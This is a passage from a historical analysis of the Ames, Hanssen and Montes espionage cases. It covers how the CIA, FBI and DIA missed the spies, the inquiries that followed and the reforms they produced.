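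The most elaborate attempt came in June 1988, when a KGB officer told the CIA that five of the cases Ames had betrayed had failed because of poor technique. Analysts spent much of the next two years on his information. He may have been Aleksandr Zhomov, codenamed GTPROLOGUE by the CIA. Zhomov offered to sell the CIA an account of how the KGB had caught the CIA's agents, and supplied forged documents that attributed the KGB's success to good surveillance and luck. He also promised to identify false volunteers before the KGB sent them, if the CIA would treat them as real to avoid exposing him. The CIA's Moscow station then had more false agents than it could easily handle. Zhomov took his payment and disappeared in July 1990.

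By late 1986, CIA staff recognised that these tricks might form a pattern. Yet even when they were sure a story was false, they did not conclude that the KGB was protecting someone. They spent their time working out whether each story was true, although the fact that the KGB kept offering stories was itself a clue.

### Tighter access to new cases

In January 1986, the division sharply reduced the number of people who could learn about new Soviet cases and limited messages from the field to the few officers working on each case. This precaution worked even though no one knew the cause of the losses. By that spring, the division's new sources appeared to be surviving.

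The restrictions probably helped, but the timing does not prove it. Ames had left for language training in October 1985 and went to Rome in July 1986, so he was already losing touch with the division's daily work. Some of the new sources may also have survived because the KGB had sent them and had no reason to arrest them. The best evidence that the restrictions protected genuine sources came much later, when the team assessing the damage identified a group whom neither Ames nor Moscow seemed to have uncovered. The team considered their reports credible but still had some doubts.

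Because new cases were surviving, some officers decided that whatever had gone wrong in 1985 had stopped, and finding the cause became less urgent. Restricting access can protect new sources from an unknown mole, but it leaves the mole in place and may make his colleagues less interested in looking for him.

In Rome, Ames headed a branch that dealt with Soviet operations, knew the real names of agents, and carried documents out of the office in shopping bags. His official meetings with a Soviet diplomat again gave him cover for delivering them. A subordinate suspected that he was not reporting all these meetings and confirmed it by checking the office database, but she did not tell any senior manager.

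### Two polygraphs

Ames took his first polygraph test after he began spying on 2 May 1986. The test recorded a reaction when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, or asked him to work for it. Ames said that his job involved pitching other people and that he was worried the Soviets might approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. When the FBI studied the charts in 1993, it thought that his reaction to the question about being pitched was still unexplained, and it also saw signs of deception about disclosing classified material.

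During a polygraph test in April 1991, Ames reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped after several hours and asked him to come back. He wrote in his notes that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". Four days later a different examiner passed Ames without difficulty.

By then the CIA had a good deal of information about the money, but the examiners had seen very little of it. In the unclassified abstract of the 1994 inquiry, the CIA Inspector General found that the agency's Counterintelligence Center had not made sure the examiners had its information. A background investigation, which included interviews with Ames's colleagues, reached the Office of Security on the day of the first session. One colleague had said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, but then retracted the remark.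 In this instance secrecy within the CIA protected Ames, because it kept the examiners from asking the questions most likely to trouble him.

Several current and former examiners blamed the failures on friendly questioning, which gave Ames no reason to fear detection. But Ames said he used no drugs or special technique and simply followed the KGB's advice to relax. The Senate committee thought that, if this was true, better preparation would not be enough and the CIA should rely less on the polygraph. Ames did fear the test, and later said he might never have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. The polygraph may therefore deter some people it would fail to catch. Once Ames passed, though, the result reassured both him and the investigators.

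### The tip about his money

Between April 1985 and November 1993 Ames spent at least $1,397,300. His take-home pay from the CIA in that time was $336,164, less than a quarter of that. In August 1989, just after returning from Rome, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia. He also bought a Jaguar. When people wondered about his spending, he let them believe that Rosario came from a rich Colombian family. He had a notarised letter prepared to show that his mother-in-law had given him the house, but nobody at the CIA asked to see it.

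In November 1989 a CIA employee told the Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. The employee was an unusually good informant, who knew about the lost Soviet cases and Ames's access to them. The employee had also known the couple before and after Rome, and so had noticed the change and knew them well enough to doubt the story about Rosario's family.

The tip went to the only investigator assigned to the losses, a fairly junior, largely self-taught officer from the Office of Security. He found no mortgage on the house. In January 1990 the Treasury Department sent him records of two large cash deposits and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107. He then went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he returned, his superiors sent him abroad to question a source about the suspected recruit in another CIA office. In June they sent him to Europe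 again to study newly opened East German intelligence files. The defector's story about a mole from the 1970s came after that.

He resumed work on Ames in September 1990 and wrote a memorandum on 5 December asking for a background investigation and a polygraph. It described Ames's deposits, house and car, but added that the money might have come from an inheritance or Rosario's relatives. He had recently spent a year investigating another employee whose extravagance had that kind of explanation, which may have made Ames's story easier to believe.

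Each further check made Ames look less suspicious. His credit union had lent him $25,000 towards the Jaguar, so he seemed to need credit. He passed the polygraph. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on thin evidence, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially secure. The investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn. The officials responsible could have obtained his bank records in 1989, but they did not know they had the legal power to do so.

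Ames remained in sensitive work throughout. After returning from Rome, he briefly headed the division's Western Europe branch, even though the division's chief had said he did not want him. In October 1990 he joined the Counterintelligence Center, where his new superiors had heard vague warnings about him but thought they could manage the risk. He worked there until August 1991 and had access to data identifying virtually every American double-agent operation, in which an agent pretends to work for a foreign service while American officers control him. He had also offered to set up a group to re-examine every CIA Soviet case for signs of trouble, which would have put him back in charge of judging sources, but the CIA did not accept the offer.

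### The bank records

In 1991 two CIA officers and two FBI agents began a joint search. They listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases and chose 29 for special attention. The choice involved guesswork, and some team members suspected other people more than Ames, but his name appeared on everyone's list.

The team compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's movements, and in the spring of 1992 it ordered the investigator to finish the financial inquiry. Banks and card companies began to answer in June. By August the investigators could compare the dates of deposits with the dates of Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986, and many of them matched. In October the team traced much of the money to his account in Switzerland.

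The bank records were useful partly because neither Ames nor the KGB controlled them. Ames had split his deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, but he could not remove their dates. The CIA and FBI had authorised the lunches, so there were records of those too. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that investigators could have compared the two sets of records in 1986. Instead, they spent years examining evidence that the KGB could alter before anyone made the comparison.

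The FBI opened an intensive investigation in 1993, tapped Ames's telephone and searched his rubbish, where it found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. It arrested him in February 1994, shortly before he was to leave for a conference in Moscow. He and his wife, Rosario, pleaded guilty in April. A court sentenced him to life in prison and her to 63 months.

### The inquiries of 1994

The Senate committee attributed the execution of ten Soviet sources to Ames, and Ames admitted compromising more than 100 operations. The committee and the CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, both thought the agency should have caught him much earlier. Hitz described him as a careless spy who went undetected for so long because the effort to find him was inadequate. Hitz found no evidence that any manager had knowingly helped Ames.

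The weak effort had institutional causes. Clandestine service officers won promotion by recruiting sources and gained little by questioning a colleague's recruits. Many also remembered an earlier CIA mole hunt that had ruined the careers of loyal officers, and were reluctant to suspect one another. Hitz accepted that counterintelligence had never recovered its standing after the excesses of that hunt, but thought people had come to use them as an excuse for neglecting it.

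The inquiries disagreed about how well the CIA had worked with the FBI. Hitz called their cooperation a model, but the Senate committee considered that the CIA had effectively rejected the FBI's investigative expertise between 1986 and 1991. The relationship improved when the agencies formed a joint team. Even then, the findings from August and October 1992 about Ames's bank accounts did not reach FBI headquarters until January 1993, although two FBI agents were on the team.

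Hitz recommended holding 23 current and former officials accountable. The CIA director, James Woolsey, reprimanded 11 people and dismissed nobody, which the committee called seriously inadequate. The committee also complained that neither the CIA nor the FBI had mentioned the losses of 1985 and 1986 in the annual hearings on counterintelligence, although the law required both to tell Congress about significant intelligence failures.

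### Controlled agents take over

The 1994 inquiries concentrated on how Ames had stayed hidden. A separate team of analysts and operations officers spent a year and a half assessing the damage he had done to American intelligence. Woolsey's successor, Deutch, summarised its findings on 31 October 1995 in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995). The team found that Ames had deprived the United States of sources, exposed the methods it used to handle others, and enabled Moscow to send carefully chosen material through agents it controlled.

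The KGB could produce a controlled agent by catching a real source and forcing him to keep reporting, or by sending one of its own people to volunteer. Either kind of agent had to convince the CIA he was genuine. Ames had judged sources for a living, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), Deutch told Congress that Ames had also given Moscow the CIA's methods for validating them. In one post alone, Ames handed over enough documents to make a stack 15 to 20 feet high. Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA* quoted Larry Combest, the Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that Ames had provided Moscow with a "veritable library" of intelligence estimates. From those estimates, Moscow could see what Washington already believed, and so what sort of false report Washington was likely to accept.

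The damage team sorted Soviet sources into three groups. It distrusted those whom Ames admitted betraying but who had kept reporting. It argued at length over those whom he might have betrayed, or whom his information might have helped the KGB find. It generally accepted reports from those who appeared to have escaped both betrayal and detection. Even reports from the first group could contain true material, as feed material usually does.

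Officers in the CIA division knew or suspected that some of these agents were under Soviet control and distributed their reports anyway. Agency rules required a warning on such reports, but one officer forwarded 16 from a confirmed Soviet-controlled agent without the warning. Deutch said this practice troubled him more than any other failing in the assessment.

The team chose about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 to examine. Deutch said in December that 95 reports from suspected double agents had gone out without adequate warning. Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had given the same total in November. He added that the CIA had believed double agents were behind 35 of them, most on weapons technology and arms control, and that 11 of those 35 had gone to presidents. The recipients were Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, who received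 at least one before his inauguration.

Deutch gave a lower figure for the White House, saying that at least three of the 95 had featured in reports to the president, one from an agent whom the CIA believed Moscow controlled and two from doubtful sources. The two men may have been counting different things, since a report can go to the president whole or as a paragraph in another document. By either count, few reached the president. The Pentagon was the more important audience for reports about Soviet weapons.

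### Why CIA officers left out the warnings

The mid-level officers who sent the reports thought they had removed the disinformation. Some considered the material genuine and worried that a warning would distract readers from it. They may have been right about some reports, but readers at the Pentagon and the White House were relying on the officers' judgment without knowing it had been exercised.

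Analysts elsewhere in the CIA could not easily correct this because they had to rely on the division's description of the source. A reports officer in the division saw the raw intelligence first and wrote that description, and the division's chief then approved the report. The description omitted who controlled the source, and analysts could not find that out by checking whether the report was technically plausible.

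The CIA was also under pressure to produce intelligence. The Pentagon's research and procurement staffs wanted intelligence on the Soviet military quickly. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, argues that the division still needed sources and reports after losing its best agents. *The CIA*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, offered the harsher explanation that the agency wanted to keep presidents from learning that its most important Soviet spies had disappeared and that it did not know why.

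Deliberate concealment would fit with the CIA's failure to tell Congress about the losses, but it is harder to prove than the simpler account, in which officers valued their remaining sources and did not want readers to discount them. The practice also continued under later reports officers after the CIA moved the one the damage team had criticised most, which suggests a habit of the office as well as one person's bad judgment. Some CIA officials denied that the practice was as bad as described and said they had identified the doubtful sources properly.

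### The dispute over weapons spending

Specter called the findings "just mind-boggling", and he and other members of the congressional committees suggested the reports might have influenced billions of dollars of weapons purchases. They pointed to the F-22 fighter, whose supporters had cited the strength of future Soviet aircraft and defences. In another case, suspect agents had provided documents about a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile, and the United States spent heavily on aircraft radar in response.

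The evidence for losses on that scale was weak. The Pentagon set up a review under Kenneth Minihan, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. By mid-November it had found no policy or purchase that the tainted reports had shaped "in and of itself". James Clapper, Minihan's predecessor, also told the House committee that the reports had not affected any decisions on policy or weapons. Combest severely criticized the damage Ames had done, but he warned that nobody had proved the claims about spending and that some of the intelligence might be true.

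On 7 December Deutch said the effect on the purchases the team had reviewed ranged from "negligible" to "measurable, but only on the margin". Moscow had wanted to persuade Washington that it was still a superpower with strong military research. The team found three cases in which Moscow's reports had influenced American analysis: a late 1980s study on US general-purpose forces, analyses that changed plans for bases and supplies in a regional war, and estimates that may have exaggerated Soviet and Russian work on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft. Deutch found no effect on arms control negotiations.

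Deutch nevertheless accepted that the reports had mattered to the wider argument about Soviet power. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) quoted him as saying that they had "a substantial role in shaping the debate", and described the assessment as confirming that the CIA and the Pentagon had overestimated Russian military capability because of tainted reports. The reports could have shaped that debate and still had only a marginal effect on any one purchase. A fighter programme depends on money, industry, Congress, rival services and many intelligence reports, so a false report would seldom decide a purchase alone, and the Pentagon review was very unlikely to find one that had.

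Specter's argument had the opposite weakness, because the presence of a false report in the file when officials bought a weapon does not show that they would have bought something else without it. The United States was already spending heavily on defence in the 1980s for other reasons. Specter did obtain a more concrete figure from a defence official, who said that buying equipment sooner than planned had cost about $200 million, a serious sum but much less than billions.

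Specter and his Democratic vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, replied that nobody yet knew the full damage, because the team had not reviewed every report from a suspect source and had left out the State Department. That is a fair objection to any firm total, but it does not support the larger claim.

The search for wasted money may also have missed much of the damage, because an audit of purchases could not count the reports that the agents Ames betrayed never wrote. According to The Spokesman-Review, those agents could have helped American officials to understand the break-up of the Soviet Union and its aftermath. Deutch said the losses had made it harder to follow internal Soviet affairs and the decline of Russian military technology and procurement. The two stages of the case thus pushed American estimates in the same direction, since controlled agents reported that Moscow was strong while the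 sources who might have reported its weakness were dead or in prison.

### The former directors' protest

Hitz now recommended holding 12 officials responsible for the controlled-agent reports, including former CIA directors William Webster, Robert Gates and Woolsey. Deutch criticised seven of the 12. Only one of them still worked at the agency, and he reprimanded that person. He said he would have dismissed two others if they had not retired, and he barred them from future employment. He reprimanded or warned four more, and took no action against the remaining five, who included the three former directors.

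The three had written to Deutch on 30 October, the day before he appeared in Congress. They said that they had known nothing about the reports and should not be blamed for them, and they asked him to state publicly that he would not hold them accountable. They also criticized Hitz, saying that his 1991 report on the Soviet division had not highlighted the problem and that none of them had seen the report. They argued that he too had failed to detect the deception and should be investigated.

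Kerrey thought the directors should have known. A CIA spokesman confirmed that Webster's office had received the 1991 report, but that does not establish that Webster read it or would have found the problem if he had. Richard Kerr, then deputy director, said he had not seen it either. He remembered a debate inside the CIA over whether Soviet military documents from suspected double agents in 1988 were authentic. The agency had sent those documents to the Pentagon anyway.

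By the end of their terms, all three directors knew that the CIA had lost nearly all its Soviet sources. The agency was still delivering sensitive Soviet intelligence, so they had reason to ask who was supplying it. They did have a reasonable defence if the warnings had disappeared before the reports reached them, since they were then as uninformed as the presidents they served. In response, Deutch had the National Intelligence Council, which was outside the clandestine service, manage a process for readers to learn more about sensitive sources. He also involved analysts and counterintelligence officers in vetting agents from the start of each case.

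## Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly in Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001. He began spying more than five years before Ames did and was arrested seven years after him.

Two official inquiries examined how Hanssen escaped notice for so long. William Webster, who had run both the FBI and the CIA, led the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, which published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). He was well informed but not detached, since he had been director of the FBI when Hanssen started spying. The Department of Justice (DOJ), which oversees the FBI, then carried out a longer investigation. Its Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), a 31-page summary of a 674-page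 classified report.

### Three periods of spying

Hanssen moved to the FBI's New York office in 1978. While still on a criminal squad there, he spent hours in an unguarded file room reading Soviet espionage cases and worked out who some of the FBI's best sources were. In November 1979 he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000. He stopped spying in the spring of 1981, after his wife caught him reading a message from the GRU in their basement. By his own account, he confessed to a priest, who told him he did not have to turn himself in.

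He volunteered again in October 1985, this time to the KGB. This second period lasted until December 1991 and did the most damage. The third began in 1999 and ended with his arrest.

| Years | Post | What he gave Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | New York, Soviet counterintelligence squad and its database | A Soviet general who was spying for the United States, and a list of suspected Soviet intelligence officers |
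| 1981–85 | Headquarters, Budget Unit and then Soviet Analytical Unit | Nothing at the time, but he later sold much of what he learned there |
| 1985–87 | New York, head of a technical surveillance squad | Three KGB officers working for the FBI, and methods of electronic surveillance |
| 1987–90 | Headquarters, supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit | Double-agent operations, the Bloch investigation, technical operations, nuclear war plans |
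| 1990–91 | Inspection staff | Inspection reports and papers taken from field offices |
| 1991–94 | Headquarters, counterintelligence management | The FBI's counterintelligence budget, and case summaries that a GRU officer refused to accept |
| 1995–2001 | Liaison officer at the State Department | Names of people under investigation, two sources in Russian intelligence, two technical operations |

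Hanssen betrayed several sources to protect himself. He exposed the Soviet general, whom the FBI called Top Hat, because he feared that the general might learn about him. His first letter to the KGB named three of its officers, Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, and described them as risks to his security. FBI agent Pluta noted in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* that Ames had named the same three men in June 1985. The KGB therefore had corroboration from two volunteers who acted independently in different agencies. Soviet authorities executed Motorin and Martynov and sent Yuzhin to prison.

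The Soviet Analytical Unit also gave Hanssen access to double-agent operations against Moscow. He handed over what the Webster panel called a "complete compendium" of them. With that list, the KGB could ignore the double agents or use them to send back false information. The GRU evidently did not benefit, because in 1993 it was still running agents whom Hanssen had exposed to the KGB. Hanssen said this puzzled him so much that he approached a GRU officer in a garage to ask why. The most likely explanation is that the KGB had not warned the GRU.

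On technical collection, Hanssen disclosed an American operation against Soviet satellite communications, a gap in the National Security Agency's (NSA's) ability to read Soviet messages, and a programme that Pluta described as enormously valuable and expensive. He also supplied a compendium of future intelligence requirements, in effect a list of what American agencies did not know and hoped to find out.

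Perhaps Hanssen's most alarming disclosure concerned the government's plans for a nuclear attack. Most accounts take these to be continuity-of-government plans, which cover how officials would keep the state running after an attack. He took a Top Secret volume on these plans from headquarters, photographed it in the back seat of his car and returned it.

### Watching the investigators

Through his posts, Hanssen could also see how close the FBI was to catching him. In early 1986 FBI officers showed a KGB defector a photograph of Viktor Cherkashin, the KGB officer to whom Hanssen had addressed his first letter, and asked whether the defector knew him. Hanssen learned of the question, thought it odd, and wrote to the KGB in June, wondering whether the FBI could tell that Cherkashin had received a large sum for an agent. The question would have meant little to most readers of the file, but it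 gave Hanssen an early sign of where the FBI might be looking.

Late that year the FBI discovered that the Soviets had arrested Martynov and Motorin, and set up a six-person task force to find out why. The task force could not determine who in the FBI had known about the two cases, because the Bureau tracked documents poorly and staff often shared secrets with people who did not need to know them. The task force did not investigate any employees, but in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

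Hanssen had returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor the month before. He later told the inspectors that he found the job "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the access it offered. According to Wise's *Spy*, a history of the case, two of the unit's analysts were reading decades of reports from defectors and recruited sources for hints of a mole in the FBI. Hanssen, himself a mole, shared a cubicle with them and was responsible for preparing and overseeing their study.

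The DOJ Office of the Inspector General does not confirm that Hanssen directed the study. Its public summary describes what appears to be the same study, but mentions no role for him in it or in any other FBI study of possible moles. The claim therefore rests on Wise, although Hanssen's post makes it plausible.

The study could have failed without interference from him. The team took the old allegations in chronological order and by late 1988 had analysed only those from the 1950s and 1960s. It concluded that there had been two spies in the FBI before 1964. The FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989, before the team had reached the recent losses. A second study, finished in November 1988, examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones, but the study suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause.

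There is better evidence that he told Moscow about this work. Pluta recorded that on 18 July 1988 Hanssen left the KGB more than 530 pages, including a Top Secret FBI review of allegations about Soviet moles. The review identified the defectors and recruited sources behind the allegations and described what each had said. The KGB could use it to see which of its secrets had reached the FBI and from whom.

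Hanssen's warning to the KGB about Felix Bloch, a State Department official, shows how quickly such access could wreck an investigation. On 27 April 1989 Bloch spoke by phone with a man in Austria whom American intelligence knew to be a Soviet spy living under a false identity. The FBI opened an investigation the next day. Hanssen told the KGB about it on 22 May, and in early June the spy left suddenly for Moscow. On 22 June a caller told Bloch that his contact was ill and that "a contagious disease is suspected". The FBI questioned Bloch that day and the next, but he denied spying and the investigation got no further.

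In December 1991 Hanssen broke off contact with the KGB. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspectors were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new mole hunt. That knowledge probably helped him decide when to stop.

Hanssen's approach to the GRU officer in 1993 could have exposed him. The officer thought it was an American trick, and Russia complained to the US government that a man calling himself a disaffected FBI agent had offered secrets. The FBI opened an investigation but did not identify Hanssen, who followed its progress on the bureau's computers.

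From 1995, Hanssen had a terminal at the State Department connected to Automated Case Support, the FBI's new case-management system. He searched it for his own name, home address, and the places where he left packages and signals for the Russians, hoping to find out whether the FBI had opened a case on him or identified one of his sites. He ran thousands of searches for sensitive material he had no reason to see. The system could record who searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after someone made an allegation.

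### The pursuit of Brian Kelley

After Ames's arrest, the FBI put enormous resources into finding another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging. It decided early that he worked for the CIA and settled on Brian Kelley, a veteran counterintelligence officer there. Kelley was a reasonable suspect because he had studied Soviet spies who lived abroad under false identities and had worked on the Bloch case, which the mole had betrayed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, whose report does not name him, found the initial choice of suspect understandable given the information available.

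The assumption that the mole was in the CIA was less well founded. In March 1993 the joint FBI and CIA team reported that 40 CIA employees had known about the operations lost in 1985 and 1986. It gave no comparable list for the FBI, which could not say which of its own employees had known about them. Investigators who start from a list of people with access will probably look for their suspect on that list, so the FBI's poor record-keeping helped to shield its own staff. The inspectors also found that the FBI was reluctant to suspect itself without a lead to a particular person, even though it had information that the mole might be an FBI employee. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its employees during the search.

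Once the squad had chosen Kelley, it struggled to consider anyone else. It found no conclusive evidence against him, but some of his behaviour seemed ambiguous or suspicious. Its members also believed an objective, scientific process had led them to him, which made them more confident than the evidence justified.

Several people could have challenged the squad but did not. Senior FBI managers had serious doubts about Kelley's guilt but deferred to the investigators. CIA officers also worked on the case, but the FBI did not treat them as equal partners and withheld information about suspects outside the CIA. Justice Department lawyers could not judge the case properly because the FBI did not tell them about the case's weaknesses and setbacks. In a 70-page report, the squad told them without reservation that the CIA suspect was a KGB mole and asked whether they could prosecute him.

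Wise writes that the FBI pursued Kelley for three years and that the CIA suspended him for nearly two. Prosecutors were still reviewing the report when the FBI learned that Hanssen was the mole. The FBI later cleared Kelley.

The mistake also gave Hanssen a reason to start spying again. In the spring of 1999 he came across the investigation while searching the case system. The FBI had meant to keep it off the system, but staff had accidentally uploaded many of the documents. Within a day Hanssen knew the suspect's name. He later said he had decided to warn the KGB to save the man, but he also had large debts and hoped to make about $100,000. The inspectors thought both the discovery and the money had led him back to spying.

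While the FBI concentrated on Kelley, Hanssen sent the Russians the true names of several people under investigation for espionage, and information about two FBI sources in Russian intelligence. In November 2000 he left them his largest package, between 500 and 1,000 pages, most of which he had taken from the case system.

### The file from Moscow

The FBI solved the case by buying evidence from a Russian source. Wise puts the price at $7 million and says the FBI obtained Hanssen's actual file from KGB headquarters.

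The file did not contain Hanssen's name, because he had never told the KGB who he was and had refused to meet its officers. In November 2000 he wrote to the Russians that his anonymity had been "my best protection against betrayal by someone like me", meaning a mole in their own service. It had protected him for 15 years, but the KGB had kept other evidence of his identity.

In August 1986 a KGB officer spoke to Hanssen by telephone about a package left in the wrong place, and roughly two minutes of the call survived on tape. Two FBI analysts who had worked with Hanssen for at least five years recognised his voice. The FBI also obtained a plastic bag he had used to wrap one of his deliveries and found two of his fingerprints on it. As with Flora Solomon's testimony against Philby, the evidence came from outside the suspect's own service and was beyond his control.

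The FBI began to monitor him only then. In January 2001 it gave him a new job at headquarters so that it could watch him without raising his suspicions. Agents searched his car and office and found classified documents and a memory card holding letters to the Russians. On 12 February they found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him under a stage in a Virginia park. Six days later they arrested him after he left a package for the Russians at another park. He had kept checking FBI records for signs of an investigation, but he went to the park anyway. He pleaded guilty in July 2001 and received a life sentence the following year.

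### How much was skill

Hanssen kept his name from the Russians, encrypted his disks and knew how the FBI conducted surveillance. He preferred to leave packages under footbridges near his home because he thought simple arrangements were safer than elaborate ones.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General rejected the idea that Hanssen was a "master spy". He used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. He deposited much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters, and he suggested that the Russians recruit his best friend. His searches for his own address and signal sites would have been very hard to explain if anyone had looked at them.

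Hanssen was also careless in his ordinary work. In 1992 he broke into a senior colleague's computer, then reported it himself, saying he had done it to show that security was poor. No one questioned the excuse. Technicians later found a password-breaking program on his computer at the State Department, and he said he had needed it to install a colour printer. He was not punished either time. In 1997 investigators asked Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying for Moscow, whether he knew of other spies, and he mentioned the 1992 break-in. They did not pursue the lead because the FBI already knew about the break-in.

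Another warning came in August 1990, when Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck and the supervisor later disagreed about exactly what Wauck had said, but the inspectors thought the report justified some inquiry. The supervisor dismissed it. No rule required him to pass it on, and no central FBI office collected such reports.

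Hanssen never took a polygraph or completed a financial disclosure form in 25 years at the FBI. The Bureau reinvestigated his background only once, in 1996. The investigators had no access to his personnel file or credit reports, did not interview him, and spoke mainly to references he had chosen. They found several warning signs, which the Bureau did not resolve.

It is harder to know whether those checks would have caught him. Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying, and the CIA had evidence about his finances for years before using it well. After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers asked for random polygraphs, but the Bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared loyal employees would fail. Kelley's experience suggests this was a serious concern.

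The checks might have deterred him, however. Hanssen said that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that proper financial disclosure would have been the greatest deterrent. His account calls for some caution, because he had an interest in blaming the Bureau and had made at least one doubtful claim about himself. He told the Russians that he had chosen this path at 14 after reading Philby's memoirs, which were not published until 1968, when Hanssen was in his twenties. Still, his behaviour fits what he said about deterrence, since he took obvious risks with his bank account and computer searches after learning that no one checked them.

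The case for auditing computer use is stronger than that for the polygraph because it does not depend on how Hanssen would have reacted. His searches were already on record, and both inquiries concluded that an audit would have drawn attention to him. Hanssen told the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs that "any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system".

The commission traced much of the weakness to the FBI's work on ordinary crime. Criminal investigators solve cases by sharing information, so they tended to see compartmentation as an obstacle and security jobs as bad for their careers. Some of that resistance was reasonable. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, senior managers removed restrictions from the case system because the restrictions were slowing the investigation. But they did so essentially without consulting the security staff, and material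 from secret national security warrants became available throughout the Bureau.

### Reforms

The Webster panel's main proposal was an independent security office whose head would report to the FBI director. At the time, eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices shared responsibility for security. The panel also recommended financial disclosure for all staff, polygraphs for those with the most sensitive access, and regular computer audits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*, the panel found that the FBI had not properly restricted about 500 sensitive cases.

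The Inspector General's 21 recommendations dealt more directly with the risk that someone assigned to find spies could be one. They included a permanent unit to look for spies within the FBI, a senior post in its counterespionage section for officials from the CIA and other agencies, and rules to remove possible suspects from an inquiry. Audits would alert investigators when employees searched for signs that they were under suspicion. People with unusually broad access would be checked more often than others, and someone outside the FBI would lead the damage assessment after a serious betrayal.

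The FBI made some changes quickly. Senser (2002), in *Testimony of Mr. Kenneth H. Senser*, told the Senate that the FBI was transforming its internal security. By mid-2003 it had a Security Division, had started random polygraphs and was about to introduce financial disclosure. But the case system remained insecure, and every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could still open every case in their division. The FBI declined to fix this, saying it planned to replace the system soon.

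Four years later, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) that the FBI had made significant progress but had not completed some crucial reforms, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. Its example was Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst who had sent dozens of classified documents to opposition leaders in the Philippines. His colleagues had raised concerns, as Wauck had about Hanssen, but supervisors were slow to respond, and the FBI investigated aggressively only after another agency alerted it.

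## Ana Montes, the analyst who wrote the assessments

The FBI arrested Ana Montes at her office in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) on 21 September 2001, seven months after it caught Hanssen. She had worked there for 16 years and had spied for Cuba the whole time. Her job was to tell generals, officials and members of Congress what Cuba's armed forces could do and what its government intended, so investigators had to ask whether she had distorted her analysis as well as leaked secrets.

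The fullest public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), a heavily censored report that the House Intelligence Committee requested. Its investigators collected more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed Montes.

### Recruitment

In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a part-time graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. She was angry about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. That summer a fellow student, who was working for Cuban intelligence, asked whether she would help some friends who needed Spanish news articles translated. A US indictment unsealed in 2013 alleged that the student was Marta Rita Velázquez, who had been a lawyer at the US government's aid agency. The "friends" were a Cuban intelligence officer in New York,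 and over dinner in December Montes agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague. CNN (2016) reported that she later told a college friend about the trip.

Montes applied to the DIA that June and started work in September. She always insisted that the Cubans had not sent her there, but her lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had picked the job for her and helped her apply.

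The DIA hired Montes before it had finished checking her background. When it completed the check in June 1986, it found that she had claimed a master's degree the university had not yet awarded. Officials could not agree whether this was a problem for the security staff or the personnel office, and neither took formal action. In 1991 she admitted that she had also misreported an episode in her past. A reviewer observed that she seemed to "twist the truth" to suit herself, but the DIA renewed her access. The next year she asked for her own security file under the Privacy Act, photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans.

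### Memory and the polygraph

Montes met Cuban officers in restaurants, at first in New York and from about January 1986 around Washington, usually every two or three weeks. She decided early on never to take classified papers out of the building, where guards searched bags at random. Instead she memorised what she read, then repeated it at the meetings or wrote it down. This method suited an analyst, whose job was already to reduce many reports to a few important points.

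She also assumed that the DIA could trace her computer use, so she looked up only subjects she could explain as part of her job. An audit like the one that would probably have exposed Hanssen would have made her look like a hard-working Cuba specialist. Her bank records would have been little help either, because she spied out of conviction and the DoD Office of Inspector General found no credible evidence of payments on the scale that Ames or Hanssen received.

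Unlike the CIA, the DIA did not give applicants a polygraph in 1985, and Montes knew this when she applied. She later took one as an employee and passed. The published review withholds the details of how she passed. *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, an article on a website that campaigns against the test, says she and Velázquez had learned countermeasures in Cuba before she joined the agency.

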